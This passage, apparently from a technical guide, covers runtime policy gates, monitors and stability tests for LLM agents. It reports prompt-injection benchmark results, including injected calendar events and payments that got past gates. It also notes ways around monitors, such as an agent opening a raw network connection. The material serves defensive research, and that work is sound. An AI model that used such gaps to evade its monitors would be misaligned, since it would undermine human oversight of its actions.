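1. **Parse.** Code splits the policy into separate clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its answers vary, and the compiler later drops proposals that only a minority of the attempts produced.
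3. **Resolve.** Code checks each proposed rule, then repairs or rejects any that can't work.
4. **Materialize.** Code saves the surviving rules with the policy sentences they came from, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

The model completes the phrase "block when…" with a condition from a fixed list and names the tools the rule applies to, without writing any code. For example, from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it chose the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The fixed list ended a problem with an earlier version, in which the model wrote rules freely and sometimes got them backwards, blocking what the policy allowed.

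People still have to prepare the list of conditions. Yu and colleagues wrote 34 for three customer service domains, with code to evaluate each one. They also recorded which arguments each condition reads and which tools can change it from blocking to allowing, so the Resolve pass can find faulty rules by comparing lists of names. The test policies came from the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench, and the extraction model was Gemma 4 26B, an open model small enough to run on a company's own machines.

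| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline, of 79 | Retail, of 53 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 | Exempt that tool |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 | Apply the rule only to writes |
| Reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Remove the tool from the rule |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist in the domain | 5 | 0 | Reject the rule |
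| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Reject the rule |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) | |

The compiler merged duplicates and dropped minority proposals, leaving ten airline rules and five retail rules. To see what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues compiled a separate set of proposals without them. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked.

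Rules extracted by a stronger model still need checking. When a leading commercial model did the extraction, six of the 91 rules it proposed read arguments that their tools lacked. Another of its rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools, but the airline domain has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

The checks examine rules one at a time, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole rule set with a solver, a program that searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would break a safety requirement. The solver covers only the requirements that somebody has written down. At run time, ActGov also relies on a language model to supply some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, so a correct rule can still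 receive a wrong input.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still mean the wrong thing. The telecom policy that Yu and colleagues used while developing NOMOS included an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them.

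They caught the faulty rule by running the rules over old conversations from an agent without a gate. For each combination of rule and tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have blocked in conversations that ended successfully. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, but none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The developer could therefore remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the other.

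Replay needs only old transcripts, without a language model or new test cases, but its results need interpretation. NOMOS flags a rule for a tool when it would have blocked at least 90% of the calls in successful conversations. None of the airline or retail rules reached that level, but the confirmation rule came close by blocking five of six bookings. Yu and colleagues attribute most such refusals to agents making several writes after one confirmation. With a live gate, the agent could ask for confirmation again, which a recording can't show. A successful conversation may also contain a violation that the benchmark missed.

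### What the compiled rules achieved

Yu and colleagues also tested the rules with Gemma 4 26B as the agent, on 50 airline tasks with five attempts each and 114 retail tasks with four attempts each. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a gate judged by its own rules will always look perfect. The share of writes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. On the looser reading, in which one confirmation can cover several announced changes, it fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail.

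The airline agent also made fewer writes with the gate, 116 compared with 353 without it, because the gate refused 226 attempts. Task results suggest that the violation rate wasn't low just because the agent rarely acted. The average success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the chance that four attempts at the same task would all succeed rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, though only the second increase was statistically significant. In the shop, the number of writes and the success rate barely changed.

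The same airline rules also worked with a different agent model, Llama 3.3 70B. Violations fell from 86.9% to 7.1% of writes, and task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the gate, this agent made only 28 writes in 250 runs, so the 7.1% rate represents just two violations.

Yu and colleagues rebuilt a judge called PolicyGuard to compare with the gate. Over 250 airline conversations, PolicyGuard made 347 model calls, while the gate made none and took about three microseconds per decision. Task success didn't differ significantly, so the gate's advantage here was its speed and cost. But the judge's results depended heavily on which model it used. When a small local model did the checking, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate.

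### The cost to legitimate work

The rules meant to stop prompt injection were the most burdensome. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of AgentDojo's four domains and compiled it. Each policy's main rule lets the agent act only on targets the user has named, though the banking policy also allows accounts in the transaction history.

| AgentDojo domain | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Harmless tasks completed, without → with gate |
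|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

On Slack tasks, the gate stopped the attacks but also nearly all of the useful work. A typical task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link it found by reading messages, which is also how it receives malicious links. A rule based only on what the user named treats both links the same way. The gate blocks less useful work in banking because most payments go to accounts the user named or has paid before.

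Much of the Slack result came from correcting one defect. The first set of compiled rules checked a `recipient` argument on tools that had no such argument, so those rules never fired and 14.3% of attacks succeeded. The compiler then replaced the condition with one that covered channels, users and links. After that no attacks succeeded, but the working rules also interfered more with harmless tasks, and completion of those tasks dropped from 57.1% to 14.3%.

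The test behind these security results was also favourable, because Yu and colleagues wrote the policies with knowledge of the benchmark and designed some of the conditions with the last three domains in mind. The customer service policies, by contrast, came with τ²-bench.

### What still got through

All three remaining airline violations involved baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses for which the compiler produced no rule, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 involved missing confirmation, nearly always because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. The gate gives no warning when a rule is missing, so somebody has to compare the finished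 rules with the policy document clause by clause.

Other rules allowed more than the policy sentences they were compiled from. The travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. In one attack, the user had asked for an email, so the gate let the agent create the attacker's calendar event. In banking, the agent sent money to a known account on an attacker's instructions in eight of 288 attacked runs. The attacker gained nothing, but the user hadn't asked for those payments.

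The basic economy rule, by contrast, was too strict. It blocked every use of `update_reservation_flights`, but that tool also changes the cabin, and the airline lets basic economy passengers upgrade. An audit of refusals on recorded runs found four such false blocks. The hand-written rules used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so they counted the upgrades as violations. Yu and colleagues found the error only by having another language model review the refusals and then checking its objections against the records. They have published every rule but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can examine the rules but can't rerun the experiment.

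### FORGE, the in-car checker and RefineAct

NOMOS compiles its rules before deployment and doesn't change them afterwards. Other systems differ in who writes the rules, when they are written, and what happens if the agent keeps breaking them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which adds rules about what may have influenced an action. The in-car checker can work out which actions are missing. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a system that writes new rules for every request.

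| System | Source of the rules | Check on the rules before use | If the agent keeps breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Policy document and hand-written conditions | Structural checks and replay | The call stays blocked |
| FORGE | Rules written by hand or translated from a policy | Comparison with the policy, plus tests for conflicts | The call stays blocked |
| In-car checker | Policy document, compiled in the first conversation that uses it | Tool names and arguments | The draft goes out after a limited number of revisions |
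| RefineAct | The user's request | Syntax | The call can go ahead after three retries |

FORGE uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Neither the email tool nor the address has to be suspicious. The danger comes from the combination, which FORGE expresses like this:

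```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two lines mean that an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on something tainted. Similar rules define `HasSecret`. Because the second rule refers to itself, it can trace influence through any number of messages, tools and agents. A chronological log can't do this reliably when several agents work at once, since an earlier event in one agent's work may have had no effect on another's. But Datalog has no built-in support for time, so a 24-hour limit is easier to write in temporal logic.

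Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts about what happened. An agent that opens a raw network connection, for example, bypasses the monitor. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the rules match the policy. A language model can translate a policy into Datalog, but someone has to check that the rules cover every requirement and add nothing that the policy doesn't support.

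With three commercial models as agents, FORGE raised average task success on τ²-bench from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. In another system, where several agents research drug side effects, the rules required an agent to get approval before querying a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

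Tracking influence can prevent an agent from completing harmless tasks. FORGE can't determine which parts of a conversation affected a model's output, so it treats the output as influenced by all of them. Once the agent has read one untrusted page, everything it does afterwards counts as tainted. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and prompts that repeated the user's request, a policy that blocked all important actions after untrusted input reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 83.7% to 33.2%. With a policy that checked the origin of individual arguments, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks.

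The in-car checker handles rules that require an action. One policy clause requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The compiler turns this into a condition on the window positions and a template for the missing call. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the checker returns two calls, one to close the driver's window and one to close the passenger's. The checker simulates the proposed actions first, so it would also detect a window opened by the assistant's own plan.

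Bouchekir and colleagues surround this with 25 deterministic gates that check things such as identifiers, confirmations and claims to have finished a task. The system compiles a new policy without any work from a developer, but it does so as the first conversation begins, which leaves no time for anyone to review the rules. The checker can also fail to block problems in several cases. If a gate crashes, it blocks nothing. If problems remain after the last round of revisions, the published algorithm requests one more revision and releases it without another check.

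Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system, using Claude Opus 4.8, in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. It solved 53.3% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 50.0% for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. It solved 80.0% at least once, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. Each attempt used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is a long time for a driver to wait.

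RefineAct needs no policy document. A language model converts the user's request into a goal and a series of steps in Prolog, a logic programming language, and each step lists what must be true before it can run. In one example, the user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The generated rules require the agent to check the balance and ask the user for confirmation before the transfer. But no step compares the balance with $1,000, so if the account held $800, the rules would still allow the transfer once the user confirmed it. The syntax check can't catch this error because the rules are valid Prolog.

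Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks with simulated tools. Safety failures fell from 77% to 39% of tasks, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. They say the agents with and without RefineAct used equivalent models, but they name o1 as the agent's model in one place and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in another. If only the agent with RefineAct used o1, the stronger model could explain part of the improvement. The remaining 39% also reflects a design choice that lets the agent carry out its last proposal if it fails to correct a blocked action in three retries.

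Rules drawn from a request can also be only as specific as the request. When Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another system that generates rules for each task, on AgentDojo's banking attacks, it let through 16 of 288. All 16 were in tasks such as "pay the bill, like last month", where the user hadn't named the recipient's account. Progent had no basis for restricting the payment in these tasks, whereas the compiled banking policy limited payments to known accounts however the user phrased the request.

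## Turning stability into a test a program can run

Most of the rules described so far apply to one action at a time, while a stability criterion applies to a pattern, such as an agent staying within bounds during a run or behaving the same way in a second run. To test for stability in code, a developer needs a number the program can compute and a limit to compare it with. Each sense of "stability" needs its own test, and an agent can pass one while failing another.

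| Sense of stability | Quantity | Example of a rule | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate: a controller provably settles a machine | Largest real part of the eigenvalues of `A + BK` | Accept if below `−3.9/T` | A design based on a wrong model of the machine |
| Bounded drift: evidence stays close to what the agent expects | Average of recent squared mismatches, divided by their normal variance | Raise an alarm above 3 | An agent that has come to expect the wrong evidence |
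| Agreement: repeated runs propose the same action | Share of runs that propose the most common action | Accept at four out of five | A mistake that most runs share |
| Progress: the agent doesn't go round in circles | Number of identical calls among recent ones | Stop at three | A single forbidden call |

### A certificate for a controller

In control engineering, "stable" has an exact meaning. Take a machine whose state `x` is a list of numbers, such as speeds and angles, measured as deviations from where they should be. A controller reads the state and applies the input `u = Kx`, where `K` is a table of gains. In a linear model without outside disturbances, the state then changes as

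`dx/dt = (A + BK)x`

where `A` describes how the machine behaves on its own and `B` how the input affects it. The eigenvalues of `A + BK` determine what happens to a deviation. Each eigenvalue λ contributes a term that grows or shrinks like `e^(λt)`, so if every λ has a negative real part, every deviation dies out. To shrink a term to 2% of its size within `T` seconds, the real part has to be below `−3.9/T`, because `e^(−3.9)` is about 0.02. That gives a test a program can run:

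`accept K only if max Re λ(A + BK) < −3.9 / T`

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, describe a system called S2C that designs controllers to meet such conditions. A language model turns a request such as "settle quickly and reject disturbances" into numerical targets. A conventional solver then looks for two matrices, `P` and `Y`, that satisfy

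`(AP + BY) + (AP + BY)ᵀ + 2αP ≺ 0`, with `P ≻ 0` and `α = 3.9 / T`

The symbol `≺ 0` means that all eigenvalues of the matrix on the left are negative, and `P ≻ 0` means that all eigenvalues of `P` are positive. If the solver succeeds, the gains are `K = YP⁻¹`, and the solution proves that a weighted size of the state, `xᵀP⁻¹x`, always shrinks at a rate of at least 2α. This proof does not depend on the language model's assessment of the design. A larger inequality of the same kind limits how strongly disturbances can affect the machine.

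S2C found a stabilising controller for all 14 machines in a benchmark, while solving the same conditions once, without revising the targets, worked for 71%. But 12 of the 14 were already stable, so a controller that did nothing would have passed a test of stability alone on those, which is less strict than the conditions on speed and disturbances.

A design can pass such a certificate and still miss a requirement, as happened with one of the machines, NN1. The request specified a settling time of 16 seconds, which makes α about 0.244, and an overshoot below 10%. The final design had eigenvalues of −0.310 and −0.310 ± 0.594i, so it passed, and in simulation it settled in 15.9 seconds. But it overshot by 34.2%, because the inequality doesn't constrain overshoot. S2C measures overshoot but doesn't enforce a limit on it.

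In the same example, the largest real parts of the eigenvalues in the first three designs were −0.21, −0.16 and −0.17, so all three decayed too slowly for the original target, although the solver was supposed to enforce the decay condition. A gate should therefore compute the eigenvalues from `K` itself instead of relying on the solver's report. It should also keep the user's limits where the language model can't change them. S2C's instructions tell the model to relax the disturbance limit by 20–30% when the solver finds no solution, and in the NN1 run the model proposed a settling time of 17 seconds. A certificate for relaxed targets is still exact, but it doesn't prove that the design meets the user's original ones.

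The proof also covers only the model of the machine, which S2C assumes is linear, accurately known and free of motor limits. An airline agent has no known `A` or `B`, so tests for language-model agents have to measure behaviour rather than prove properties of it.

### Drift away from the evidence

One such measurement comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking things like the position of an aircraft. The filter predicts the next measurement and compares it with the real one. Small mismatches are normal, but a run of large ones means that the filter has lost track. Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, applies this idea to an agent that gathers evidence with tools:

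```
v(t) = mismatch between expected and observed evidence
e(t) = v(t)² / S
D(t) = average of e over the last H steps
alarm if D(t) > limit
```

`S` is the variance of the mismatch when the agent is working normally, so `e`, the surprise energy, is around 1 for an ordinary mismatch. Suppose `S` is 0.01 and the last three mismatches were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their energies are 1, 4 and 9, which average 4.67. If the limit is 3, the average is above it and the program raises an alarm. Squaring gives large mismatches most of the weight, and averaging keeps a single mildly odd search result from setting off the alarm.

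Or calls an agent stable if the energy and its average both stay below fixed limits with high probability, and adds that a stable agent isn't necessarily correct, which the experiment illustrates. The agent worked for 30 steps on each question, drawn from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages. Or encoded the agent's state and each retrieved passage as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and defined the mismatch as one minus their cosine similarity. From step 5 on, Or sent the search tool a query from a different question, so the tool returned genuine but irrelevant passages.

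The monitor detected drift in 79.2% of 120 episodes, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. Only 3% of those detections led to a recovery, defined as the average falling back below a stricter limit.

The agent without a monitor appeared more stable. Its state moved towards whatever evidence arrived, so irrelevant passages eventually stopped registering as unexpected, and its drift score fell even as it moved far from the original question. Separately, Or tracked the distance from the starting point as one minus the cosine similarity between the current state and the first one, but didn't use it to control the agent. A limit on this distance might have caught the unmonitored agent, but it would also raise alarms on tasks that legitimately lead away from their starting point.

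The detection rate is hard to interpret. The drift score crossed its limit in 79% of the episodes with recovery mechanisms but only 7% of those without. Or's explanation for the low figure is that instability often goes undetected without monitoring. In the published algorithm, however, the two agents behave identically until the first alarm, so the alarm should go off equally often for both. Something else must have differed between them. The experiment also covered only one kind of task, with an agent that wasn't built to answer the questions well, so it provides little evidence of how often an alarm predicts a wrong answer.

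Anyone who copies the method also has to choose the limit carefully. The original limit was the 95th percentile of scores from normal operation, so 5% of normal scores exceed it. A 30-step run with a window of three produces 28 scores. If the scores were independent, 76% of normal runs would raise at least one alarm. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but a developer still needs to count false alarms per run rather than per step.

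The timing limits what a drift check can protect. The program can compute a mismatch only after the tool has returned its evidence, and if the tool was a write, the commit has already happened. The score can still protect later actions if a gate uses it as a condition:

```
reject if the tool writes data and D(t) > limit
```

With the average delay in Or's experiment, this rule would have let through any write in the first seven steps after the fault.

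### Agreement between runs

An agreement test asks the model for the same decision several times and counts the answers:

`agreement = runs proposing the most common action / all runs`

The program might accept a cancellation only if at least four of five runs propose it. Each run has to stop after making its proposal, before it changes any record. This still isn't a gate in the strict sense, because the votes come from new model calls.

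Voting works well if the runs make unrelated mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explicitly assumes that the chance of two runs both failing is the product of their separate chances, and that failed runs rarely give the same wrong answer. If each run is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that the model has misunderstood the rule on basic economy tickets and proposes the same forbidden cancellation in 90% of runs. The probability that at least four of five runs propose it is

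`5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.919`

The wrong cancellation therefore passes the vote about 92% of the time. Requiring all five runs to agree reduces this to 59%, but it also blocks the correct action 41% of the time when the model is right in 90% of runs.

Shared mistakes of this kind are common. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) sorted 94 questions by an agent's results over repeated runs. The agent was right at least 80% of the time on 62 questions. On 21 others, it was right at most 20% of the time yet gave the same answer in at least 60% of runs. The remaining 11 had mixed results. On most of the questions it found difficult, this agent consistently gave the same wrong answer instead of visibly disagreeing across runs.

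*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) explains how this happens in multi-step work, where an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path that later steps follow. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Agreement was more useful for deciding when not to answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6–14 points for three of the four models, but the agent then answered only 54–62% of the questions. On 5.5–10% of tasks, the runs agreed on a wrong answer, which no agreement threshold can filter out.

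When small models answer hard science problems, higher agreement between runs can accompany lower accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), the answers with the highest agreement were correct 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model. The Llama model was more accurate on the questions where its runs agreed least.

Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

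`10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5`

The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls the result "confabulation consensus" and models it with a hidden common cause, such as shared training data, that sometimes leads many agents to the same wrong answer. A majority vote then counts each of those answers separately, even though they share one cause.

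Agreement on the sequence of tools may be more informative than agreement on the answer. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 19 tasks to six models and collected 1,140 runs. Where a model tended to call the same tools in the same order, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% where the order varied a lot. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to correctness. A developer could use variation in tool order to find unreliable tasks without knowing the right answers. Arguments still matter to a gate, because a call to `cancel_reservation` with the wrong reservation number has the right structure but cancels somebody else's trip.

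The same test works with small changes to the input. The program can reword the customer's request, which should leave the proposed call unchanged. The developer has to decide which changes should make no difference, because some small changes, such as moving JK9O19's booking date to 12 May, should change the agent's decision.

### Judges with steady verdicts and unsteady reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether a judge that gives the same verdict every time, and so seems safe to use in place of a gate, is equally consistent in its reasons. Four models, from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to Llama 3.1 405B, produced 320 texts for two simulated personnel tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. The same four models then judged every text 90 times against a list of yes-or-no questions, with settings chosen to minimise randomness.

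For each question, Shergadwala measured two things:

```
verdict stability   = share of runs that give the same yes or no
reasoning stability = largest group of matching justifications / all runs
```

Average verdict stability was above 99% for both tools, on factual questions and on questions of style. Reasoning stability varied enormously:

| Question for the judge | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
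| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the career statement short enough? | 30% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the career statement's headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

On the first question, a judge would return "yes" in nearly every run but with a different word count, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another. Shergadwala calls this the stability trap. Users can notice a problem when the verdict changes, but they have no reason to check a steady verdict, so the invented count stays in the record.

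The verdicts may still be right despite these figures, since counts of 185 and 192 both lead to the right answer if the real count is 188. The measure also treats 185 and 186 as different reasons, which makes word counts look especially unstable. But a judge that can't count will eventually be given a text of 203 words, and its verdict can't be predicted from its record of agreement. Shergadwala advises leaving word counts, formats and exact matches to code.

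### Progress without repetition

An agent can also fail by repeating the same steps. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe an agent that had to calculate an average profit from a file. It found the right value in the first few turns, then kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. They counted a run as stuck if it contained three or more identical tool calls in a row. By this test, nine of 28 runs got stuck, mostly on tasks with an ethical conflict or a malicious request. The sample was tiny. Seven models, now old, each did four tasks once in this condition.

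The usual way to detect repetition is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the tool's name and arguments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as the same hash appearing twice within a window of `W` steps:

`loop if hash(i) = hash(j) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W`

Taken literally, this would flag an agent that reads a reservation, changes it and reads it again to confirm the change. Practical systems therefore allow more repeats. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that keeps the fingerprints of its last 20 calls and detects a stuck loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check because limits on total steps took effect too late. After five identical calls in a row, the software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the model that it is repeating itself. After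 eight identical failing calls, the software ends the run.

In the two-stage version, any change to the arguments ends the streak, so an agent can read a long file page by page without triggering the rule. An agent that alternates between two useless calls also avoids a streak, but a count over the last 20 calls would catch it. Neither rule catches an agent that rewords the same hopeless search each time, so a limit on the total number of steps is still necessary as a last resort. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that a loop not covered by such a limit can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely.

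A more direct test measures progress itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, define a run as stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases:

`E[V(s(t+1)) | s(t)] ≤ V(s(t))`

Here `s` is the agent's state and `V` is its distance from the nearest acceptable end state. Under this definition, an agent that repeats one harmless lookup forever also counts as stable, because `V` stays the same. A usable rule has to require `V` to decrease within some number of steps.

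It also needs a distance that code can compute without a benchmark's goal state. For some tasks, a count of missing items is enough. Rebooking a passenger might require an identified customer, a reservation, a new flight, a payment method and a confirmation, so `V` starts at 5. If it goes 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, a rule that stops the run after three steps without a decrease would stop it at the sixth value. This rule catches reworded searches that a hash misses, as long as they don't fill in any of the missing items. The count doesn't show whether the agent found the right flight.

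### When corrections arrive late

Checks can themselves make a system less stable if their corrections arrive late. Let `x` be the size of an error, and suppose that at each step a verifier removes a fraction `k` of the error it saw `d` steps ago:

`x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)`

The table follows an error that starts at 1, with `k` = 0.8 and the same starting value for all earlier steps.

| Step | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
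|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 0.22 | −3.20 |

Without a delay, the error disappears almost immediately. With a delay of one step, the verifier keeps correcting an error that has mostly gone, so the value swings past zero before it slowly settles. With a delay of two steps, each swing is larger than the last. In all three columns, the verifier's corrections are equally strong and always oppose the error it measured.

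Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derives the exact limit for a group of agents that discuss a claim while a verifier corrects them. For the equation above, the error dies out only if `k` is positive and below

`2 · sin(π / (4d + 2))`

The limit on the verifier's strength is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.618 with two and 0.285 with five. Discussion between the agents can raise the limit if it happens without delay and some of them already hold the correct value. For example, if discussion alone would halve the error each round, the limit at a delay of two steps rises to 0.78. But if the discussion is as late as the verifier, its strength is added to the verifier's, and the sum must stay within the original limit.

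Itkin used eight questions with numerical answers to test whether language models show this behaviour. A program calculated a delayed correction and told the agents to follow it. With `k` at 0.5, the error should in theory settle without a delay and grow with a delay of five steps. At five steps, the agents' average estimate swung to both sides of the correct answer in 96–100% of runs for five models and in 58% for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. Models can therefore pass on an unstable correction when a program supplies one. Because the experiment imposed the equation on the agents, it doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking works the same way.

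Checks against real evidence don't necessarily remove the effect. The argument that they do is that a factual error can shrink to zero but can't become negative, so a correction has nothing to overshoot. The September revision of Itkin's June 2026 paper shows that this argument holds only if nothing keeps introducing new errors. If some agents keep repeating false claims, the error can cycle through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever without going below zero.

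The revision also includes a larger test with 400 factual questions, three agents that could change their answers and four that always gave wrong ones. Itkin compared immediate verification with a five-step delay, but the result was inconclusive because the agents often declined to answer. Depending on how one scores the missing answers, the delay could have made the errors fluctuate more or less. So the evidence doesn't show that factual checks remove the effect or that delaying them causes oscillation.

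A gate just before the commit largely avoids outdated objections because it judges the current proposal. Slower reviewers can still raise them, such as a judge that reads the conversation in the background and sends its objections several steps later. A program can label each objection with the step it refers to, then check whether the agent has since changed the part in question, much as it would reread a record before writing to it. If the part has changed, the program discards the objection.

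### What control theory assumes about an agent

Several writers have tried to apply control theory to an agent's whole behaviour, sometimes borrowing only its vocabulary. *CyberCorrect* (2026), for example, treats the language model as the machine and an error detector as its sensor, and uses "overshoot" for a correction that damages correct text. These comparisons can help a developer see which part of a system is missing, but they don't provide the guarantees that engineers have for real machines.

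Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, go further and prove theorems. They consider an AI agent that runs a physical system and can adjust its own parameters, switch between controllers, call tools and change its goals. Each of these uses up part of a shared stability budget. In the simplest case, the agent adjusts parameters and switches controllers, and the system stays stable if the average time between switches is longer than

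`ln ν / (γ − Lρ)`

Here `γ` is how fast deviations die out under a fixed controller, `ρ` limits how fast the agent changes its parameters, `L` measures how much those changes matter, and `ν` is the largest factor by which a switch can increase the measured deviation. If `γ` is 1 per second and `ν` is 2, an agent that doesn't change its parameters can switch every 0.7 seconds on average. If its adjustments use up half the margin, so that `Lρ` is 0.5, it can switch only every 1.4 seconds on average. Delays from reasoning and tool calls reduce the margin in the same way.

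The practical lesson, that an agent that reacts slowly should change its strategy less often, is plausible. In a simulation without adaptation or delay, the formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable when switches were about 1.2 seconds apart. But Eslami and Yu simulated small linear systems with simple switching rules, not language models.

The theorem relies on conditions that a language-model agent doesn't normally meet. For every controller the agent may choose, somebody has to find a function that measures the deviation and prove that the function shrinks at a known rate. The speed of the agent's changes must have a known limit, and so must its delays if it calls tools. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these limits may be hard to verify for large language models, and they set the ambiguity of language to zero in their equations. The theorem also guarantees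 a return to one fixed point, which doesn't suit an airline agent that gets a new goal with every customer.

A developer can enforce some of these assumptions instead of hoping that they hold. In the arrangement that Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend, the language model only adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. They treat a hallucination as an error `δ` added to the ideal setting. If the controller's output changes by at most `L` times any change in the setting, then

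`change in the machine's input ≤ L · |δ|`

and a controller that tolerates disturbances of that size keeps the machine near its target. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system would still have to prove that its own errors are small enough. Their survey identifies the widespread lack of such proofs as the central open problem in the field.

For a numerical setting, a gate can supply the missing limit on the model's error. If a model sets the temperature of a building, the program can reject anything outside 18–24°C, so the error can't exceed six degrees whatever the model outputs. The controller's stability no longer depends on the model being right, although the building may still be uncomfortable.

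Cancelling a reservation has no comparable scale, because JK9O19 is either cancelled or not. A mistake of one character in the reservation number can affect a different passenger, so a small error in the model's output, measured by `δ`, doesn't guarantee a limited disturbance. For decisions like this, the developer has to go back to a rule that checks the particular call against the record.

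## Handling rejections over a long workflow

When a gate rejects an action, the task is still unfinished, and the program running the agent has to select what to do next. This happens often in a long workflow, because even an accurate gate will reject something in most runs.

### Responses to a rejection

| Response | What the program does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Returns the reason and lets the agent propose something else | The agent can meet the condition, for example by asking for a missing confirmation |
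| Repair | Changes the faulty part and keeps the rest | One value or file is wrong and the rest is sound |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state and discards the work that relied on the fault | The fault lies in an earlier step and its effects are reversible |
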